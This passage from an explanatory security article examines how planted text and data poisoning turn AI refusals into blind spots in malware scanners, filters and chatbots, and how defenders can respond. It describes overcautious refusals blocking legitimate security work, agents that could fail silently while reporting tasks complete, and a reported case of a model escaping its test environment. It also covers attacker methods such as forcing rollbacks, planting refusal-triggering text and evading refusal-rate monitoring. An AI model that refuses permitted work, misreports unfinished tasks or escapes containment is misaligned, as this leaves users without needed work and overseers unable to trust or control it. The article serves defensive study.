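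The filter's operator can remove some of the feedback by showing a random 5% of readers no warnings and training only on their reports. The warnings then can't influence the reports, so if the attacker can still add a point each week, the shift settles at about 1 point instead of 5. But training on much less data could make it easier for an attacker to add that point, and those readers see more abuse without a warning. Switching off a guardrail against weapons requests for a random group of users would be unacceptable.

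Hu and Duan propose a way to undo occasional attacks. Their system compares the last two updates, cancels out the influence of earlier ones, and calculates a score that jumps when either batch looks unusual. It then restores the model from before both updates, because it can't tell which one the attacker poisoned. In tests on two sets of photographs, each split into 100 batches with ten poisoned, the system detected every attack. On one of the sets, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

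Each rollback can throw away a good batch along with a bad one, and if most batches were poisoned, the system would learn almost nothing. An attacker could also trigger a rollback deliberately. A spammer could send a batch of strange messages just as a new spam campaign begins, so that the filter discards the update that would have taught it to recognise the campaign.

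## What a system should do when its constraint fires

Developers can't prevent every misfire, but they can decide how the rest of the system responds. If a check gives no usable result, a system can fail open and let the case through, fail closed and block it, or escalate it to a person or another check. For a malware scanner, a refusal is a missing result, because the company still doesn't know whether the file is safe.

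### Three responses to a refused file

Suppose a company uses a model to scan 10,000 files a day. Twenty of them are malicious and contain refusal-triggering text, and the model refuses to analyse any of them. It also refuses about 100 harmless files by mistake. A person needs 10 minutes to review each refused file. One day an attacker uploads another 2,000 harmless files with the same text, and the model refuses those too.

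| Response to a refusal | Ordinary day | Day of the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 20 malicious files get through | 20 malicious files get through |
| Fail closed | About 100 harmless files blocked | About 2,100 harmless files blocked |
| Escalate to a person | 120 reviews, or 20 hours | 2,120 reviews, or 353 hours |

If reviewers cost $60 an hour, escalation normally costs $60 for each malicious file, but $1,060 on the day of the upload. The delay may matter more than the money. Three reviewers working eight hours each can check 144 files a day, only 24 more than the usual load, so they would need about 83 days to clear the extra 2,000. Meanwhile, the company still has to choose between blocking the waiting files (failing closed) and letting them through (failing open). ESET warns that attackers could cause such delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review.

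The company can protect its reviewers by sending refused files to an automated check first. One option is a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs a file and records what it does. A sandbox that flags 90% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones would flag 18 malicious files and 105 harmless ones on the day of the upload. Reviewers would have 123 files to check, about the usual number, but the sandbox would miss two malicious files.

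Failing closed makes sense for a company that can wait a day for a new package. But an attacker who got refusal-triggering text into an urgent security update could delay it. A developer can reduce the disruption by blocking less at a time. For example, a travel site can drop one suspicious review and answer from the others.

### Failing open by accident

Some systems fail open because nobody planned for a refusal. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means the request succeeded. The example response in the documentation contains no text from the model. A scanner that searches such a response for the word "malicious" would find nothing and pass the file. To avoid this, the developer has to check a separate field that gives the reason the model stopped.

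Mistakes of this kind are also common outside AI. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks security risks in web applications, added the mishandling of exceptional conditions to its 2025 top ten. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* lists fail-open behaviour among the problems in this category.

Other systems fail open by design. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response includes an error message that the customer's software can detect. Failing open keeps the service running, but an attacker who slowed the filter could get unfiltered answers from any product that didn't check for the message.

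When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent might instead fail silently, leaving a computer exposed while reporting the task complete. Developers are also likely to tell such an agent that it has authority to do security work, and in Campbell and colleagues' data, requests that claimed authority were refused more often. An agent should therefore record every refused step as unfinished, and the software that runs it should not accept the task as complete while any such step remains.

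### The argument against aggressive refusals

After the Hades attack, John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at the Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to civil society, argued that aggressive refusals create blind spots that attackers can exploit. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Defenders use language models to read files that attackers wrote.
2. Some models refuse when a file contains text on a forbidden subject, even if the user only wants to know whether the file is safe.
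3. Attackers can guess which subjects cause refusals, and adding text about them costs almost nothing.
4. A file that a model refuses gets less scrutiny than one it reads.

If all four are true, an attacker can use a model's refusals to hide malware, and a model that refuses more readily gives the attacker more ways to do so.

The first premise is clearly true. The second holds for only some products, since JFrog found that Claude refused to scan an infected file that ChatGPT analysed. ChatGPT also refuses requests for weapons instructions, so a developer can keep that constraint and still make a model useful for scanning. The important thing seems to be whether the constraint takes account of the task, and "aggressive" is a slightly misleading word for one that doesn't.

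The third premise is partly right. Developers forbid many of the same subjects, but an attacker can't count on any particular text to work, because a few weapons-related strings had no effect on Claude in Guzmán Lorenzo's test.

The fourth premise is about the scanner around the model. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026), an essay on Hades, argues that the scanner is at fault, because a refusal that is reasonable in a chat becomes a vulnerability when a scanner treats it as the end of the analysis. In the example above, the sandbox reduced missed files from 20 to two without any change to the model.

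For scanners, this reply seems right, and fixing the pipeline also protects against garbled answers and other missing results unrelated to safety. That fix helps less when an analyst needs the model's answer itself. Hugging Face, for example, could not have reconstructed its intrusion by sending the log to a sandbox, because its staff needed a model that would read it.

### The safety penalty

Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that refusals add to legitimate security work, and argues that attackers avoid it because they can download models with far fewer restrictions or remove the safety training from others. According to Talos, these models have also closed most of the gap in reasoning that once gave defenders a reason to tolerate stricter ones.

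Talos recommends that organisations monitor how often their models refuse and aim for "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. They can do this by keeping a fallback model for refused tasks or using one that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run on their own machines. It adds that this isn't an argument against safety measures on other companies' models.

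Attackers do face some penalty. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes another Talos study, based on chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed. The hackers mostly used closed models, which suggests that unrestricted ones were not yet as good or as convenient. They also got past the guardrails easily, so the penalty was probably small.

Making models refuse less would also harm people. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned the accounts of users who were trying to develop malware with ChatGPT, including programs for stealing passwords. The users appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Weaker refusals would presumably have made ChatGPT more useful to them.

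The attack on Hugging Face illustrates both dangers. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had happened during an evaluation of OpenAI's own models. Talos writes that OpenAI had removed a model's guardrails for the exercise, and that the model escaped from its test environment. The missing guardrails may therefore have contributed to the intrusion, and the constraints on other models delayed the response to it.

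### Less restricted models for vetted defenders

AI companies have tried to avoid this dilemma by relaxing constraints only for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work, and that approved professionals can use models that block less. OpenAI's equivalent program is called Daybreak. The table shows the main rules as of late 2026.

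| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of access | Defense, Red Team and Specialized | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| Open to individuals | Defense only | Blue only |
| Most restricted level | Review in collaboration with the US government | Separate approval, with further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Use in products for customers | Not yet open | Only through a partner programme |

The last row matters most for malware scanners. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm can apply for its staff to use Anthropic's models in customer work, but it can't yet apply to sell a scanner built on them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved partners can already build OpenAI's models into their products, with safeguards such as logging and human oversight. One partner, Cisco, is testing the models in scanners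 that look for hidden threats in software supply chains, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*.

Approval doesn't necessarily solve the problem of planted text. As the essay on Hades points out, checking a user's identity tells a company who is using the model, but doesn't tell the model what task it is doing. Both programmes relax constraints on cybersecurity, and OpenAI states that its other safeguards still apply. The Hades comment was about biological and nuclear weapons, so it might still trigger a guardrail that cybersecurity approval doesn't relax. Someone could test this by giving the same model the same file with and without trusted access.

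Access also has gaps. Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis but doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable general model. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an approved company that forgets to turn them on will still get the usual refusals. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow for a company that first runs into refusals during an attack.

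Some defenders never get access. According to OpenAI's support pages, applicants who fail verification can't retry or appeal. The company also removed some individuals' access after correcting an error in its verification process, so even approved defenders need a fallback. One security practitioner told SC Media that they still use the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate analysis.

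An attacker's obvious response is to steal an approved account. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key, and Anthropic is phasing in phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Both companies also monitor use, which has a downside for honest members. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Members objected that OpenAI might use the data to train competitors to their businesses. OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

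Johnson also describes how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, to touch only the systems its user had authorised. A constraint on what a model does to other computers is less vulnerable to planted text than one on which subjects it will read about, though an attacker could still try to deceive the model about which systems are authorised.

### Separating data from instructions

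Cohen recommends putting a suspicious file inside a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything in it is material to analyse. The essay on Hades goes further and proposes separating a program's code from its comments before a model receives either. Conventional tools would check the code, and the model would read the comments as untrusted text.

The October 2024 version of Microsoft's filter could make a similar distinction. It checked a user's latest message for violence, hate and other harmful content, and checked any input the developer had marked as a document for planted instructions. Marking a retrieved report as a document would make violent text in it less likely to block an innocent question, but a user could try to hide a harmful request in a marked document.

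The evidence for this measure is mixed. Shafran and colleagues tested two training methods against jamming, and one limited the attack while the other often made it worse. Marking a file as data may also have no effect if a separate guardrail checks the whole input without using the marks.

An attacker who knows that a scanner removes comments can put the text in the code itself, such as in function names. Guzmán Lorenzo got Claude to refuse in much this way, by adding readable functions that worked like real malware. Against retrieval systems, an attacker can write a plausible document that contains no instructions, as Li and colleagues did. Separation is still worth doing because it takes little effort and stops the crudest attacks, but it can't be the only defence.

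### Reporting what refused, and why

A scanner can respond properly to a refusal only if it detects it. Tech Jack Solutions reports that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a guardrail weakened its answers to some requests without notifying the developer. Two days later, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to another model and a stated reason. Silent weakening is especially dangerous in a scanner because the poor analysis looks complete.

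Anthropic's software now reports the policy area that triggered a guardrail, such as cybersecurity, and lets developers distinguish a guardrail block from a refusal by the model itself. Inspect, the UK government's AI Security Institute's tool for testing models, records the same information and can retry a refused request on another model.

These reports could help a scanner find planted text. A malware analyst would expect some refusals on cybersecurity grounds, but a refusal on biological grounds is odd for a package that formats dates. The scanner could move that file to the front of the queue. In bioinformatics, the field Hades targeted, this signal would be less useful because legitimate packages also contain text about biology.

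The essay on Hades recommends also logging which part of the file caused the refusal. The essay and Cohen both treat planted text as evidence against a file. This is reasonable for setting priorities but risky as an automatic verdict, because a rival could plant the text in an honest developer's project to get it blocked.

Detailed reasons also help attackers. Someone who can submit files and see the policy area for each refusal can try different texts until a refusal looks routine. A scanner should therefore give the full reason to its operators and only a general result to whoever uploaded the file. This won't stop attackers who test their files on the same commercial model with their own accounts.

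### Testing for induced refusals

Developers usually test whether a guardrail stops harmful requests and how often it blocks ordinary ones. Campbell and colleagues propose that safety tests also measure refusals of legitimate, authorised work, how those refusals affect the task, and whether models respond properly to context. These tests would reveal accidental misfires, but testers also have to alter the inputs deliberately to find misfires that an attacker could cause.

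For the scanner, a tester could take files with known contents and make two copies of each, one with refusal-triggering text and one with neutral text of the same length. Running both through the whole system would show how often the added text changes the final verdict. Testing the model alone would miss a scanner that treats refusals as passes, and would count refusals that the scanner handles well as failures. The tester should include harmless files, because a system that blocked every altered file would otherwise get a perfect score.

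The earlier experiments give good reason to run such tests and to repeat them after each update. Gemini blocked JFrog's file in one setting and analysed it in another, and newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger than older ones.

Even if none of 300 altered malicious files gets through, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, and that limit applies only to texts like the ones tested. An attacker will look for a text the tester didn't think of. The test would be more realistic if a search program or a hired attacker adapted the text to the system, but that takes more work.

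### Checks that fail for different reasons

A second check helps most when it is unaffected by the text that stops the first. ESET advises against letting one language model declare code safe on its own, and recommends using several layers and several models. If two models each refuse half of the attacker's files for unrelated reasons, only a quarter of the files will be refused by both. But a second model that refuses for the same reasons as the first will refuse the same files, so it adds nothing.

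Li and colleagues' results suggest that real models are often closer to the second case, since some of their documents blocked nearly every model they tried. Automatically retrying a refusal on another model from the same company is convenient but may not help, since Claude blocked the file in every setting JFrog tested. A model from another company, or one that runs without a separate guardrail, might do better.

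Tools that don't interpret the text are more independent. Cohen notes that several features of JFrog's sample could be detected without a model. For example, the package claimed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a script as soon as someone installed it.

Attackers already know how to evade such tools by scrambling code or checking whether it is running in a sandbox. But they then have to defeat two defences with different weaknesses, and language models are good at detecting scrambled code. The essay on Hades acknowledges the work involved, including writing software to separate code from comments in several languages and rules for combining conflicting results. It describes this as one-time work, which is optimistic, since someone has to maintain each tool as attackers adapt.

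### Monitoring refusal rates by group

If an attacker poisons a model so that it refuses one group's requests, the overall refusal rate may barely change. A developer can look for such refusals by comparing rates between groups of users, topics and sources of documents. Suppose a model normally refuses 1% of harmless requests, and one group sends 50 a day. If a poisoned model refuses 23% of that group's requests, as Al Mamun and colleagues' medical chatbot did, it will refuse about 12 a day, and the developer should notice at once. If it refuses 3%, it will refuse only one or two a day, which could easily be chance. After 20 days, though, it will have refused about 30 requests instead of the expected 10.

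The developer has to record refusals inside the system as well as those that users see. In the poisoned CV screener, the model refused to write a summary, and the employer saw only a low score. A difference in refusal rates between groups does not prove an attack, because chemists and security analysts get more refusals for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Sending the same request with only the group changed gives much better evidence.

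An attacker can evade monitoring by targeting a group that nobody tracks or by keeping refusals too rare to stand out. They could also send many borderline requests from accounts that appear to belong to one group, so that the developer loosens a working guardrail. Monitoring by ethnicity or religion also requires sensitive user data, which many companies would rather not hold. Testing with artificial requests avoids the need for this data.

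The same idea applies to a classifier with a fairness constraint. Before deploying a retrained classifier, a lender can compare its decisions with the old one's in each group. If they differ more than expected, the lender can keep the old classifier while someone checks the records from the smallest subgroups. In the lending example with ten false records, the change would affect at least 80 people, so even a loose limit would catch it. An attacker could trigger repeated alarms to keep an outdated classifier in place, so the lender also needs a deadline for each check and a trusted set of records to retrain on if the new ones fail the check.
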